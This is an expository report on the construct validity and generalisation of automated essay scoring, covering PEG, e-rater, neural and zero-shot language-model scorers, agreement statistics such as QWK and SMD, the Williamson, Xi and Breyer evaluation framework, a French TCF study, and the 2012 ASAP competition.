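# Construct validity and generalisation of automated essay scoring

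## How automated essay scorers work and what makes a score valid

Automated essay scoring (AES) is the use of computers to score essays, usually by predicting the score that a human rater would give. Testing programmes use it because it is faster and cheaper than human scoring. Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer (2020), in *Digital Module 18*, a course for measurement specialists, define automated scoring in general as the use of algorithms to score open-ended answers by mimicking human scoring. However, a program may reproduce raters' scores without measuring the qualities on which the raters based them. It may also reproduce them well on essays like those its developers used but badly on essays by other students or on other topics.

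A prompt is the writing task given to the student, and a rubric is the written criteria raters use to score the essay. Raters give either a holistic score, which is one number for the whole essay, or trait scores, which are separate numbers for qualities such as organisation and grammar. Researchers judge an automated scorer by comparing its scores with a reference score, which is the human score or combination of human scores that they treat as correct.

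### Three families of scorer

The oldest scorers add up weighted text features. Ellis Page described one of them, Project Essay Grade (PEG), in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967). Work on PEG had begun at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Page distinguished a "trin", an intrinsic quality that matters to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice, from a "prox", something a computer can count that approximates it, such as the proportion of uncommon words. At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program counted thirty proxes in each, including commas, prepositions, spelling errors and average word length. Multiple regression found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' judgments, and the weighted sum correlated with those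 judgments at 0.71. The best single predictor, at 0.53, was variation in word length within an essay, although no teacher would give that as a reason for a good mark.

E-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999, belongs to the same family. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version with only ten features:

- Four are rates of error per word, in grammar, usage, mechanics and style.
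- Two come from a program that labels the parts of an essay (thesis, main ideas, support, conclusion). One compares those parts with a standard five-paragraph plan and the other takes their average length.
- Two describe the words themselves, by how rare they are and how long.
- Two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays at each score level.

The program standardises each feature, takes a weighted average, and linearly rescales the result to match the mean and standard deviation of one human rater's scores on the training essays.

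E-rater therefore always uses human scores to group essays for the vocabulary comparison, and usually uses them to set the weights and fix the scale. Attali and Burstein point out that experts can set the weights instead, and argue that the machine score then depends very little on human scores. They are right about the weights, but the developers also chose features that correlate with human holistic scores, so raters' preferences still affect which features e-rater uses. Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, criticise regression-based scorers in general because their features usually have no worked-out connection to a theory of good writing, and their weights are chosen to best predict the scores of one particular group of readers.

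Neural models don't need a predefined list of features. Developers usually start from an encoder such as BERT, a network that has already learned statistical patterns of language from a large body of ordinary text. The encoder turns the essay into a long list of numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into a score. Fine-tuning on scored essays then adjusts the whole network to bring its output closer to the human scores, so those scores shape the features as well as their weights. PEG's developers had to choose features such as comma counts themselves, whereas a fine-tuned network can use any pattern that helps predict the score, and nobody has a list of those patterns. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, report that these models agree better with raters on the standard datasets but remain hard to interpret and still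 have trouble with new prompts and populations.

General-purpose language models can score essays without any scored examples, a practice called zero-shot scoring. Kucia and colleagues gave several open-weight models an essay and either short or long instructions. The short instructions gave little more than the traits and the scale. For holistic scoring, they told the model that it was an expert grader and asked for a whole number from 1 to 6. The long instructions added the full rubric, with a description of each score level. The researchers used human scores only at the end, to compare them with the model's output. Human judgment still had an indirect influence, since people wrote the rubric and the text from which the models learned. But no step in the procedure ensures that a 3 from the model means the same as a 3 from the raters. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating the average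 discrepancy on a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for it, which uses human scores to set the scale, much as e-rater's final adjustment does.

### What a score is supposed to mean

A construct is the ability or quality that a test is meant to measure. For an essay test, it is writing ability as defined for that test, and definitions differ. For example, support for claims is a criterion in a rubric for persuasive essays but may not be in one for stories. Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct.

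The standard account of validity comes from Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning of scores, not of the test itself. No one can therefore say whether e-rater is valid without first specifying what its scores are supposed to mean and for which writers. He also held that researchers must keep gathering evidence on whether a score means the same thing across groups and settings, so testing a scorer on new prompts and new writers is part of validating it.

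Messick named two threats to validity, both present to some degree in every assessment. The first, construct underrepresentation, arises when an assessment leaves out important parts of the construct. PEG had this problem, as Page acknowledged that it largely ignored order and sequence, although word order is crucial to a human reader. Shuffling the sentences within each paragraph of an essay would make the argument incoherent but leave all thirty of PEG's counts unchanged. How much such an omission matters depends on the construct. Li and Ng (2024), in *ICLE++*, had annotators score persuasive essays for overall quality and for ten traits, and the persuasiveness of the argument correlated most strongly with overall quality (0.72). A scorer that doesn't measure persuasiveness therefore omits the trait most closely tied to those raters' overall judgment.

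The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something outside the construct. The usual example in essay scoring is length. Attali and Burstein cite a common finding that a scorer that uses only essay length agrees with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, and they add that such a system is clearly not valid. Length predicts the score because stronger writers tend to write more in a fixed time, but a length-only scorer would also give a padded essay a higher mark than a brief one that made the same case. Messick calls the effect construct-irrelevant easiness when it makes a score too high and construct-irrelevant difficulty when it makes a score too low.

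Messick warned that people will dispute what counts as irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of a test of "mathematical power". Similarly, an examiner might decide that writing a lot in thirty minutes is part of what a timed essay should measure. That decision depends on the stated construct and cannot be based on how well scores correlate with raters' scores.

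An early result from PEG shows that a scorer can predict ratings of a trait without measuring the trait itself. In 1966 eight teachers rated each of 256 essays on ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity, and Page used the same thirty counts to predict each trait. After corrections for chance and for the unreliability of the ratings, the estimated correlation was 0.78 for creativity and 0.69 for mechanics. Page offered this as an answer to critics who had said that a machine might grade mechanics but never originality. It answers them if the aim is to predict ratings, but it is evidence against the counts measuring creativity, because punctuation marks and word lengths are much closer to mechanics. More likely, pupils who write inventively also tend to use longer words, or teachers' ratings of creativity partly follow their general impression of the essay.

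Human raters can introduce both threats. If they overvalue length, an automated scorer that imitates them perfectly will too. Attali and Burstein repeat an earlier warning that human raters are highly fallible, especially with essays, and that using their scores to refine an automated scorer may make it worse.

### From an essay to a decision

Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, gave this broad inquiry a more definite shape. In Kane's argument-based approach, whoever proposes to use a test first writes down the claims that connect a student's performance with the decision at the end, and then evaluates the evidence for each. Enright and Quinlan (2010), in *Complementing Human Judgment of Essays Written by English Language Learners*, applied an argument of this kind to the writing section of the TOEFL iBT, a test of English for foreign students, under a proposal for e-rater to supply one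 of two ratings on one of its tasks. Their argument has four inferences:

1. *Evaluation*, from performance to score. The score on this essay reflects the writing skills that the task targets.
2. *Generalization*, from that score to an expected score. The student would get about the same result, on average, from other raters and on parallel versions of the task.
3. *Extrapolation*, from expected score to ability. The expected score is consistent with other measures of the student's writing.
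4. *Utilization*, from ability to use. The score helps with the decisions that schools and universities make.

Each inference starts from the conclusion of the one before, so an early failure leaves all the later inferences unsupported. Each also needs different evidence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the same framework for simulation-based assessment, lists the selection and training of raters as evidence for scoring, the sampling of tasks and consistency of scores for generalisation, and the authenticity of the test setting for extrapolation.

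Most research on AES compares human and machine scores on the same essay, which mainly provides evidence about evaluation. To study generalisation, Attali and Burstein looked at almost 2,000 students who had each written two essays on different prompts. E-rater's scores on the two essays correlated at 0.59, and the average of two human raters' scores correlated at 0.58, so e-rater was about as consistent as the two raters combined. Consistency alone does not show that the scores reflect writing ability, however, because a habit of writing at length would also show up in both essays.

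"Generalisation" has another sense in machine learning, where it means a model's accuracy on data absent from its training. For an essay scorer, this is how well it agrees with raters on new kinds of essay. Kane's inference is that a student would score about the same on another task. A scorer could agree with raters on every new prompt even if individual students did well on one and badly on the next.

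### The main datasets

Much of the published evidence comes from a few public collections of scored essays. Li and Ng report that researchers have tested the vast majority of recent scorers only on ASAP, the dataset from a 2012 competition called the Automated Student Assessment Prize. *LAILA* (Bashendy, Massoud and colleagues, 2025) presents an Arabic dataset and compares several English datasets.

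| Dataset | Writers | Prompts | Scale | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | US students, grades 7–10 | 8 | Differs by prompt, from 0–3 to 0–60 | 12,978 essays |
| ASAP 2.0 | US students, grades 6–10 | 7 | 1–6, holistic | 24,728 essays |
| PERSUADE | US students, grades 6–12 | 15 | 1–6, holistic | about 25,000 essays |
| ELLIPSE | Learners of English, grades 8–12 | 44 | 1–5 in half points, holistic and six traits | about 6,500 essays |
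| TOEFL11 | TOEFL candidates with 11 native languages | 8 | Low, medium, high | 12,100 essays |
| FCE | Candidates for Cambridge's First Certificate in English | Several; two answers per candidate | 1–40 | about 1,240 exam scripts |
| ICLE++ | University students learning English, 13 native languages | 10 | 1–4 in half points, holistic and ten traits | 1,008 essays |

The datasets differ in several columns at once, which complicates any comparison. When a scorer is moved from ASAP to ICLE++, the writers are older and working in a foreign language, and the topics and rubric are different. The role of length also differs. Li and Ng note that length confounds holistic scores in ASAP and other timed collections, whereas most ICLE++ essays are between 500 and 600 words long. Tasks vary even within ASAP, where two prompts call for persuasive essays, two for narratives and four for responses to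 a source text.

It is also unclear whether the ASAP students are native English speakers. Li and Ng describe them as native speakers, but Bashendy and colleagues list ASAP++, which adds trait scores to the same essays, as second-language writing. Treating a move from ASAP to TOEFL11 as a move from native to non-native writers assumes that Li and Ng's description is correct.

Reference scores are also produced in different ways. Attali and Burstein fitted e-rater to one rater's scores and tested it against a second rater's, Page pooled the scores of several teachers, and Li and Ng's annotators resolved their disagreements by discussion. A pooled or agreed score is less affected by any one rater's errors, so the same machine can agree more closely with it than with a single rater's score.

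### Two statistics: QWK and SMD

The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement that chance would produce, and it penalises each disagreement by its square:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{n}(H_n - M_n)^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_{n}(H_m - M_n)^2}$$

Here *H* and *M* are the human and machine scores of each essay, and *N* is the number of essays. The top of the fraction adds up the squared differences between the two scores, and the bottom is the total that random pairing of the same scores would produce on average. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

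Suppose human raters give six essays the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a machine gives them 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. The squared differences are 4, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 10. If the scores were paired at random, each human score would be matched with a 3 half the time and a 4 half the time, and the expected total would be 19. QWK is therefore 1 − 10/19, or about 0.47 . The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.88. The machine puts the essays in nearly the right order, but its scores are all in the middle of the scale.

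A little algebra turns QWK into a form that separates the possible causes of a low value:

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,r\,s_H\,s_M}{s_H^2 + s_M^2 + (\bar{H} - \bar{M})^2}$$

In this version, *r* is the ordinary correlation, the two *s* terms are the standard deviations of the human and machine scores, and the bracket contains the difference between their means. QWK falls when the machine orders essays differently from the raters, when its scores are more or less spread out than theirs, and when its scores are higher or lower on average. In the example, QWK is lower than *r* only because the machine's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the human scores have one of 1.71. If the developer stretched the machine scores to 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5, QWK would rise to 0.87 with no change in how the machine ranks the essays.

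This compression is a normal result of prediction. Attali and Burstein observe that regression produces scores with less spread than the human scores it predicts, and that narrower scores generally agree better with raters. Their tables report exact agreement and ordinary kappa. QWK, by contrast, is highest when the two spreads match, if the correlation is fixed and the means are equal. Attali and Burstein matched e-rater's spread to the human one anyway, reasoning that a second rater's scores should vary as much as the first's. The spread matters in practice because a college that required a 5 or above would admit none of the six writers on the compressed scores.

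The standardised mean difference (SMD) measures average harshness or leniency. It is the mean machine score minus the mean human score, divided by a standard deviation, commonly that of the human scores. For the six essays both means are 3.5, so the SMD is zero and does not detect the compression. It does detect a uniform shift in scores. If raters gave five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a machine gave them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation would be perfect and QWK would be 0.80, but the SMD would be 0.71, a large error for anyone near a pass mark. Because QWK also depends on how varied the sampled essays are, neither number means much on its own. Williamson, Xi and Breyer's 2012 framework sets a threshold for each and includes several other kinds of evidence.

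## The five kinds of evidence in the Williamson, Xi and Breyer framework

By 2012 the Educational Testing Service was using e-rater alongside human raters on the TOEFL and on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Its researchers needed a way to decide whether a scoring model was good enough for this use, and Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed one in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). Their specific guidelines cover automated scores that complement human scores on high-stakes tests, so a scorer that meets them is suitable for use alongside a human rater but not necessarily as a replacement. They intended the guidelines to apply also to new scorers and later versions of existing ones.

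The framework grew out of earlier work on validity. Bennett and Bejar argued in 1998, in *Validity and Automated Scoring: It's Not Only the Scoring*, that developers have to judge a scoring program together with the other parts of the test. In 2002 Clauser, Kane and Swanson applied Kane's argument-based approach to computer-scored performance tests, and in 2008 Xi asked what evidence an automated scorer needs and how much. Williamson and colleagues organised their answer into five areas. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, restate the areas, match them to the inferences in Kane's chain and apply them to a French examination.

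| Area | Question | Inference it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Construct relevance and representation | Does the scorer measure what the test is supposed to measure? | Explanation |
| Association with human scores | Does it give the scores that competent raters would give? | Evaluation |
| Association with independent measures | Do its scores relate to other evidence of ability as human scores do? | Extrapolation |
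| Generalizability of scores | Do the results hold for other tasks, prompts, test forms and writers? | Generalization |
| Score use and consequences | How do the scores change decisions, and for whom? | Utilization |

The four-step argument that Enright and Quinlan used leaves out *explanation*, the step from a student's expected score to the conclusion that the student scores at this level because of the construct, which is writing ability as the test defines it.

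### Evidence and thresholds

To examine construct relevance and representation, developers compare what the scorer measures with what the test should measure. Wilkens and colleagues list four things to check: the construct itself, the design of the tasks, the rubric and the goals of score reporting. If a rubric rewards support for claims but the scorer's features only count words or errors, the comparison reveals the omission before anyone computes an agreement statistic. Reporting goals matter because a programme that promises students a separate score for organisation needs a scorer that measures organisation. Agreement with human raters can't replace this comparison. The language-assessment researchers Barkaoui and Woodworth point out that automated scorers may use different criteria from human raters, or weight the same criteria differently, and the two can still rank most essays alike.

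The framework is best known for its thresholds, which belong to the area of association with human scores. Developers first check the quality of the human scores, because raters who often disagree about the same essay provide a poor standard. ETS acknowledged a deeper difficulty in 2013: too little is known about how raters arrive at their scores, and that could undermine confidence in programs designed to emulate them. Once the human scores are good enough, the developer applies three numerical tests:

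- QWK, or the correlation, between human and machine scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The SMD, calculated with the standard deviation of the human scores, should be no more than 0.15 in either direction.

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains the value of 0.70 as the point at which the scoring model accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. Strictly, that reasoning applies to a correlation, but a scorer with a QWK of 0.70 also has a correlation of at least 0.70. In the formula for QWK given earlier, twice the product of the two standard deviations can never exceed the sum of their squares, so a positive QWK can't exceed the correlation. A scorer with a correlation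 of 0.70 may, however, have a much lower QWK.

Requiring a correlation of 0.70 between machine and human scores is a modest standard, since it means they share only about half their variance. Even after the best linear rescaling, machine scores at that level typically differ from human scores by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, although some of that error comes from the human rater.

The limit of 0.10 on the fall in agreement excludes machines that pass the first test but are clearly worse substitutes for a rater than another rater would be. For example, a machine that agrees with two raters at 0.72 passes the first test but fails this one if the raters agree with each other at 0.85. Used alone, the limit would be too lenient where raters disagree a lot, because a machine could pass at 0.50 if the raters agreed at 0.60.

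The SMD limit keeps the machine scores centred near the human ones, so that a candidate gains or loses little by having a machine as one of the raters. If the human scores have a standard deviation of one point, an SMD of 0.15 is equivalent to giving 15 in every 100 essays one point too many. Averaging one human and one machine score would halve the shift that candidates would get from the machine alone. Opposite errors can also cancel out in the overall figure. A scorer that was 0.3 too generous to half of the candidates and 0.3 too harsh to the other half would have an SMD of about zero.

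These thresholds are conventions, and a scorer can meet them and still be a weak predictor of the human true score, which is the average that very many raters would give. Casabianca and colleagues observed this on a test item with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01.

Williamson and colleagues also wanted developers to study how the scorer would work within the test. According to Wilkens and colleagues, this means deciding how large a gap between human and machine scores should bring in an extra rater, finding out what kinds of answer the machine can't score, and simulating how replacing a human score with a machine score would affect reported scores. In *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (2012), Ramineni, Trapani, Williamson and colleagues looked for suitable agreement thresholds for unusual essays and estimated the impact on operational scores. The GRE then adopted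 e-rater as a check on the human rater, with a permitted discrepancy of 0.5. An e-rater error does less harm in this role than it would if e-rater supplied the only score, because it matters mainly when it triggers an unnecessary extra rating or fails to reveal a human mistake.

Evidence from independent measures comes from comparing the scores with something other than ratings of the same essay, such as results from another section of the test or an outside measure of writing. Williamson and colleagues expected machine and human scores to relate to such measures in the same way. For example, if human essay scores correlated at 0.40 with a grammar test and machine scores at 0.60, the machine would probably be giving grammar more weight than the raters do. The framework names no required metric for this comparison, and Wilkens and colleagues report that Williamson and colleagues thought such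 divergences rare in essay scoring.

The framework also has no required metric for generalisability. Developers should examine whether results hold across task types, prompts, genres and populations, and whether they hold when the reference score changes, for example from two raters' combined scores to a single rater's score. Developers of e-rater often had to choose between one generic model for all prompts and a separate model for each. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani compared the two in *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, using large samples from the GRE's two writing tasks and one TOEFL task, and found only small differences. Ramineni and colleagues nevertheless recommended a common model for the GRE issue task, with the overall score level adjusted for each prompt, and a separate model for each prompt in the argument task. A generic model may therefore be adequate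 for one task but second best for another in the same examination. Because no metric is required, researchers also decide how different the new essays have to be, so a test on very similar essays can be reported under the same heading as a test on a new population.

The last area is score use and consequences. Developers should compare decisions based on automated scores with those based on human scores, tell score users what they need to know to interpret the results, and consider how automation affects the test itself. They should do this for subgroups as well as for all test takers together, because errors for different subgroups can cancel out in the overall SMD.

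### The framework applied to a French examination

The *Test de connaissance du français* (TCF) certifies proficiency in French, and some versions are used in applications for French nationality or immigration to Canada. Candidates write three texts: a description, a narrative and an argument. Two raters independently place each text on the six-level scale of the Common European Framework of Reference, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient. A third rater assesses the text if the first two differ by more than one level.

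Wilkens and colleagues trained and tested eight models on 27,683 TCF essays from 852 prompts. One model was CamemBERT, a French encoder that they fine-tuned to predict an essay's level. The other seven combined it with 48 measurements of each text, mostly of vocabulary, syntax and errors. In the most accurate of these, the encoder estimates a probability for each level, and a second program then chooses a level from those probabilities and the 48 measurements. The researchers divided the essays into ten parts and rotated which parts they used for testing, so they always tested a model on essays it had not been trained on.

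For each essay, they used an unusual reference level, which was the candidate's overall level across the three texts if at least one rater had also given the essay that level. Otherwise, they used the level on which both raters agreed, and they removed essays that met neither condition. The removed essays are likely to include many of the hardest to score, so the results may be somewhat better than the models would achieve on all submitted essays.

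France Éducation international, which runs the TCF, also supplied 961 essays with much more reliable reference levels, each scored by between 9 and 55 raters. Wilkens and colleagues call these essays the "generalization corpus".

| Comparison with the reference level | Best model, main corpus | Human raters, main corpus | Best model, 961 essays | Two single raters, 961 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
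| QWK | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 and 0.89 |
| Exact level | 60% | 75% | 67% | 59% and 65% |
| Within one level | 99% | 98% | 99% | 96% and 96% |

To assess construct relevance, Wilkens and colleagues examined whether the models' levels correlate with the 48 measurements about as strongly as the reference levels do. Error frequency had the strongest correlation with the reference level, at −0.79, followed by vocabulary diversity at 0.64. On average across the measurements, the models' correlations differed from the reference correlations by 0.03 or less, and the human raters' by about 0.01. The researchers take this as confirmation of good construct relevance.

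That reading is generous. Seven of the models received the measurements as inputs or learned to predict them during training, so a close relationship was to be expected. An average over 48 measurements can also hide a large discrepancy on one of them. None of the 48 measures whether an argument is convincing, although one of the three tasks is to write an argument. Williamson and colleagues had called for a comparison with the rubric itself, but Wilkens and colleagues used correlations because that comparison would have required them to annotate the essays for each quality in the rubric.

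The evidence on agreement is much stronger. The model's QWK of 0.89 is far above 0.70 and also above the 0.83 between the two raters. However, the limit of 0.10 is hard to apply here, because the 0.83 compares one rater with another, while the 0.89 compares a model with a reference level to which both raters contributed. A fair test would compare the model with one rater at a time. The human raters' 0.91 on the main corpus is inflated for a similar reason, since their own ratings helped to determine the reference. The researchers' measures don't include an overall SMD, so the third numerical test is missing.

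QWK and correlation can also make a model look good when it often misses the exact level, as Wilkens and colleagues themselves warn. The best model found the exact level for only 60% of the essays in the main corpus. It tended to place essays at B2 or below too high and essays at C1 or C2 too low, much like the compressed scores in the six-essay example earlier. It classified about 56% of C2 essays as C1. Nearly all its errors were of a single level, so they lowered QWK only slightly, but an error of one level matters to a candidate who needs a C2 certificate and is placed at C1.

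The TCF study includes no independent measures because the researchers had no access to other scores for the same candidates. It therefore contains no evidence on whether the models' levels agree with anything other than ratings of writing. Results from a reading or listening test would have helped to show, for instance, whether candidates whom the models placed lower than the raters did were also weaker in French generally.

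To test generalisability, Wilkens and colleagues used the 961 essays with many raters. The best model did better there than on the main corpus, and it outperformed two randomly drawn raters on every measure. Their claim that the models in general equalled or surpassed the human raters throughout is slightly too strong, because CamemBERT on its own assigned the exact level to 63% of the essays, while one of the two raters did so for 65%.

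The improvement is evidence about the quality of the reference scores. With so many raters, a model that had seemed wrong may turn out to have been right. The model's results rose sharply at level C2, which suggests that some of its apparent weakness there came from inconsistent human ratings. But the 961 essays come from the same examination as the training essays, with the same tasks, scale and population of candidates. The researchers chose them to resemble the TCF's normal intake and did not control for prompt, so the prompts were not necessarily new to the models. In this report's terms, the test is neither cross-prompt nor cross-dataset. It supports using the models on more TCF essays of the same kind. It gives no direct evidence about a school examination in French, or even about the new prompts that the TCF regularly introduces, which Wilkens and colleagues say will need monitoring.

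To assess consequences, they tested for bias by checking whether the size of the errors differed between groups, whether one group's scores were too high or too low on average, and whether candidates of the same level received different scores depending on their group. They found no bias by gender, task or language of use in either corpus as a whole, but found small biases by language and task among the 791 essays in the main corpus on which the raters had differed by two levels. The absence of bias in the 961 essays offers limited reassurance, because candidates for the TCF speak more than 200 languages and most language groups in a sample of that size must be very small.

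The researchers also looked for ways to identify the models' mistakes. Exact agreement between raters averaged 78% on the essays that all four leading models classified correctly and 63% on those that all four got wrong, so the models tend to fail where people disagree. The average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.15 for the most accurate model and 0.08 for the other three. This matters if an examination board wants to send only doubtful cases to a human rater, because the most accurate model's confidence is the least reliable.

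The researchers also examined 308 essays more closely, comparing the number of lexical errors (misspellings, wrong accents and non-existent words) with the best model's scoring mistakes. At A1 and A2, the model tended to overrate essays with few lexical errors (correlations of −0.53 and −0.45), and at C2 it scored essays with more of them less accurately (0.62). The three levels in between showed no significant relationship. The C2 figure is rough because it comes from only 24 essays, but individual essays show a similar pattern. One candidate, writing to a friend about a burglary, spelled *mon sac* ("my bag") as "mont sanc". Human raters gave the letter B1, and the model gave it A1. Another candidate typed "è" instead of "e" almost everywhere, perhaps because of a keyboard problem. Raters placed that essay at B1 or B2, and the model again gave it A1.

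Spelling is a legitimate part of written French, so it was appropriate for the model to take some account of it, but the raters saw the same misspellings and judged that fluency and syntax outweighed them. The "è" essay is a plausible case of what Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty, since a faulty keyboard is unrelated to knowledge of French. The problem was not visible in the high QWK or the small average difference in correlations. Wilkens and colleagues describe their systems as valid and competitive with human raters. For TCF essays, their data support the claim of competitiveness better than the claim of validity. France Éducation international has begun to use an automated scorer together with human raters, which is the arrangement for which Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines. The human raters can also catch off-topic answers that the models can't detect.

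### What generative models add to the burden of evidence

A general-purpose language model has no list of chosen features to compare with the rubric, so a testing programme that uses such a model has to get its evidence about the construct mainly from patterns in the scores. The programme also has to answer some questions that hardly arise with e-rater.

E-rater gives an unchanged essay the same score every time, but a generative model may not, because it usually chooses its words partly at random and its score may also vary with how its instructions are worded. A programme should therefore score the same essays repeatedly, using several reasonable wordings of the instructions, and report how much the scores vary. Averaging several runs would reduce the random variation but would not change any systematic tendency, such as giving long essays higher scores.

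If the supplier replaces the model between two sittings of a test, agreement figures from the first sitting may not apply to the second. The programme needs to record which version produced each score and repeat the evaluation after a change. It should also prefer unpublished essays for the evaluation, because the model may have been trained on public datasets, and good results on them may then partly reflect memorisation.

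Generative models can write a justification for each score, but these justifications are weak evidence about the construct. A justification might cite the quality of an essay's reasoning even when a change in that reasoning would not have changed the score. Researchers can test for this by changing the reasoning and scoring the essay again.

One objection to these extra demands is that human raters are opaque too. Nobody can list the features to which a rater responds, yet examinations have relied on raters for generations. Testing programmes manage the problem by training raters, monitoring them and having more than one score important essays. On this view, a language model's results should face the same scrutiny, with no special requirement that its scores be explained. The objection has considerable merit, but different raters have partly different faults, which tend to cancel out over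 several ratings, whereas a single model applies the same fault to every candidate. Running the model five times doesn't remove that fault, and the French model could place the "è" essay at A1 every time. Consistency checks are therefore necessary but can't replace evidence about the construct.

### The case for classroom scoring without explicit construct validity

In 2018, West-Smith, Butler and Mayfield argued instead that a classroom scorer can be trustworthy without explicit construct validity. They argued that the usual defence of AES depends on hand-crafted features and on psychometric research for high-stakes tests, and that it does not suit newer algorithms or everyday teaching. Their example was Revision Assistant, a Turnitin program that students use while redrafting an essay.

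According to Campus Technology's *Turnitin 'Revises' the Writing Process* (2017), teachers using the program choose prompts from a library. For each prompt, Turnitin collected about 500 student essays, from weak to strong, with scores on a 16-point rubric. The student sees predicted scores on several traits and a few highlighted sentences with advice or encouragement.

It would be unreasonable to require a classroom tool to pass every test that an admissions examination has to pass. A wrong score does the student little harm, the teacher can overrule it, and the student can revise and try again. The program also works only on prompts for which it has training essays, so its developers don't have to show that it can score essays on unfamiliar prompts. Kane's approach also requires less evidence for more modest claims.

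Others regard evidence about the construct as a necessary foundation for every use. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) takes this view. The argument it sets out, like Kane's chain, fails if an early assumption lacks support, for example if the scorer's training did not capture the construct accurately. Low stakes reduce the harm from a bad score, but they don't make the score a measure of the construct.

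The difficulty is greater for a tool that gives advice. An admissions test needs to rank candidates correctly, and a feature that only correlates with good writing can help with that. But students who receive feedback will change the feature, which may not improve their writing. Strong writers may use longer words, for example, but a weak writer does not improve by swapping short words for long ones. Revision Assistant runs this risk because its developers based the feedback on predicted scores for altered versions of the essay. If the scoring model overvalues length or spelling, the advice is likely to overvalue it too. In this respect, classroom use needs better evidence about the construct than ranking does.

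Evidence of improved learning could partly answer the objection. In 2016–17, 33 Californian high schools used Revision Assistant. Results rose faster than the state average on several measures, including overall English and reading, where whole districts had adopted it, but schools that had adopted it without district support showed no evidence of improvement. This suggests that training, leadership or the choice of districts explains at least part of the gain. Even if the program caused all of it, it might have done so by getting students to write more drafts, whatever the scores on those drafts meant.

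The strength of West-Smith and colleagues' argument depends largely on what they mean by "explicit". If they mean only that developers need not connect each feature to a theory of writing, their position is reasonable, and it is hard to see how else anyone could use a neural scorer. If they mean that a classroom scorer needs no evidence about what its scores measure, the argument fails for any tool that tells students what to change. A fairly inexpensive study could test such a tool directly. Students would revise essays on the program's advice, and raters would score both versions without knowing which was the revision. If the program's scores rose and the raters' scores did not, the advice would be teaching students to raise their scores without improving their essays.

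## Agreement with human raters

The best-known claim that computers score essays as well as people do comes from the competition that produced the ASAP dataset. The Hewlett Foundation sponsored the competition in 2012. Nine testing companies, including ETS and Pearson, entered their scoring systems in one stage, and other software developers competed in another. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner presented the results of the companies' stage that April.

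### The 2012 comparison

Six states supplied eight sets of essays, totalling 22,029, that human raters had already scored. The companies trained their systems on about 60% of the essays, and Shermis and Hamner reported results for 4,343 of the rest. They concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones, and that it did so equally well for traditional essays and for responses to a source text. A press release from the University of Akron described the accuracy of people and software as "virtually identical".

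Les Perelman, in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2013), objected that the study never defines the writing ability the scores are supposed to measure. In four of the eight sets, students answered a question about a text, and the raters judged only how well they had understood it. One task gave students a passage about attempts to moor airships to the Empire State Building and asked them to describe the obstacles. The scoring notes list the obstacles, such as flammable gases and violent air currents, and Perelman argued that a program could score these answers well by counting key words. In five sets, the answers averaged only about 100 to 175 words. The systems also received every essay without paragraph breaks, so they could not take account of how the writer had divided it.

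A senior manager of the project told Perelman that the team had spent three months asking every state for longer essays, and that the states classify the shorter answers as essays. This explains the choice of samples but does not answer the objection, because agreement on those four sets shows that a system can reproduce ratings of reading comprehension, which is a different construct from writing ability.

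Perelman also objected to how the study compared people with machines. Shermis and Hamner compared the two human raters with each other but compared each system with the reference score, which in most sets was based on both ratings. The QWK values come from Perelman's summary of their results.

| Set and task | Reference score | Two raters | Nine systems: median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, persuasive | Sum of both ratings | 0.73 | 0.78 (0.66–0.82) |
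| 2, persuasive: ideas, organisation and style | First rater's score | 0.80 | 0.70 (0.62–0.74) |
| 2, persuasive: grammar and spelling | First rater's score | 0.76 | 0.66 (0.55–0.69) |
| 3, source text | Higher rating | 0.77 | 0.72 (0.65–0.75) |
| 4, source text | Higher rating | 0.85 | 0.76 (0.67–0.81) |
| 5, source text | Higher rating | 0.74 | 0.81 (0.64–0.82) |
| 6, source text | Higher rating | 0.74 | 0.76 (0.65–0.81) |
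| 7, narrative | Sum of both ratings | 0.72 | 0.77 (0.58–0.84) |
| 8, narrative | Both ratings, sometimes with a third | 0.61 | 0.68 (0.60–0.73) |

The median system did better than the raters in five of the nine rows. But only set 2 allows a like-for-like comparison, because there the second rater and the systems were all measured against the first rater's score. The second rater agreed with the first more closely than any of the nine systems did.

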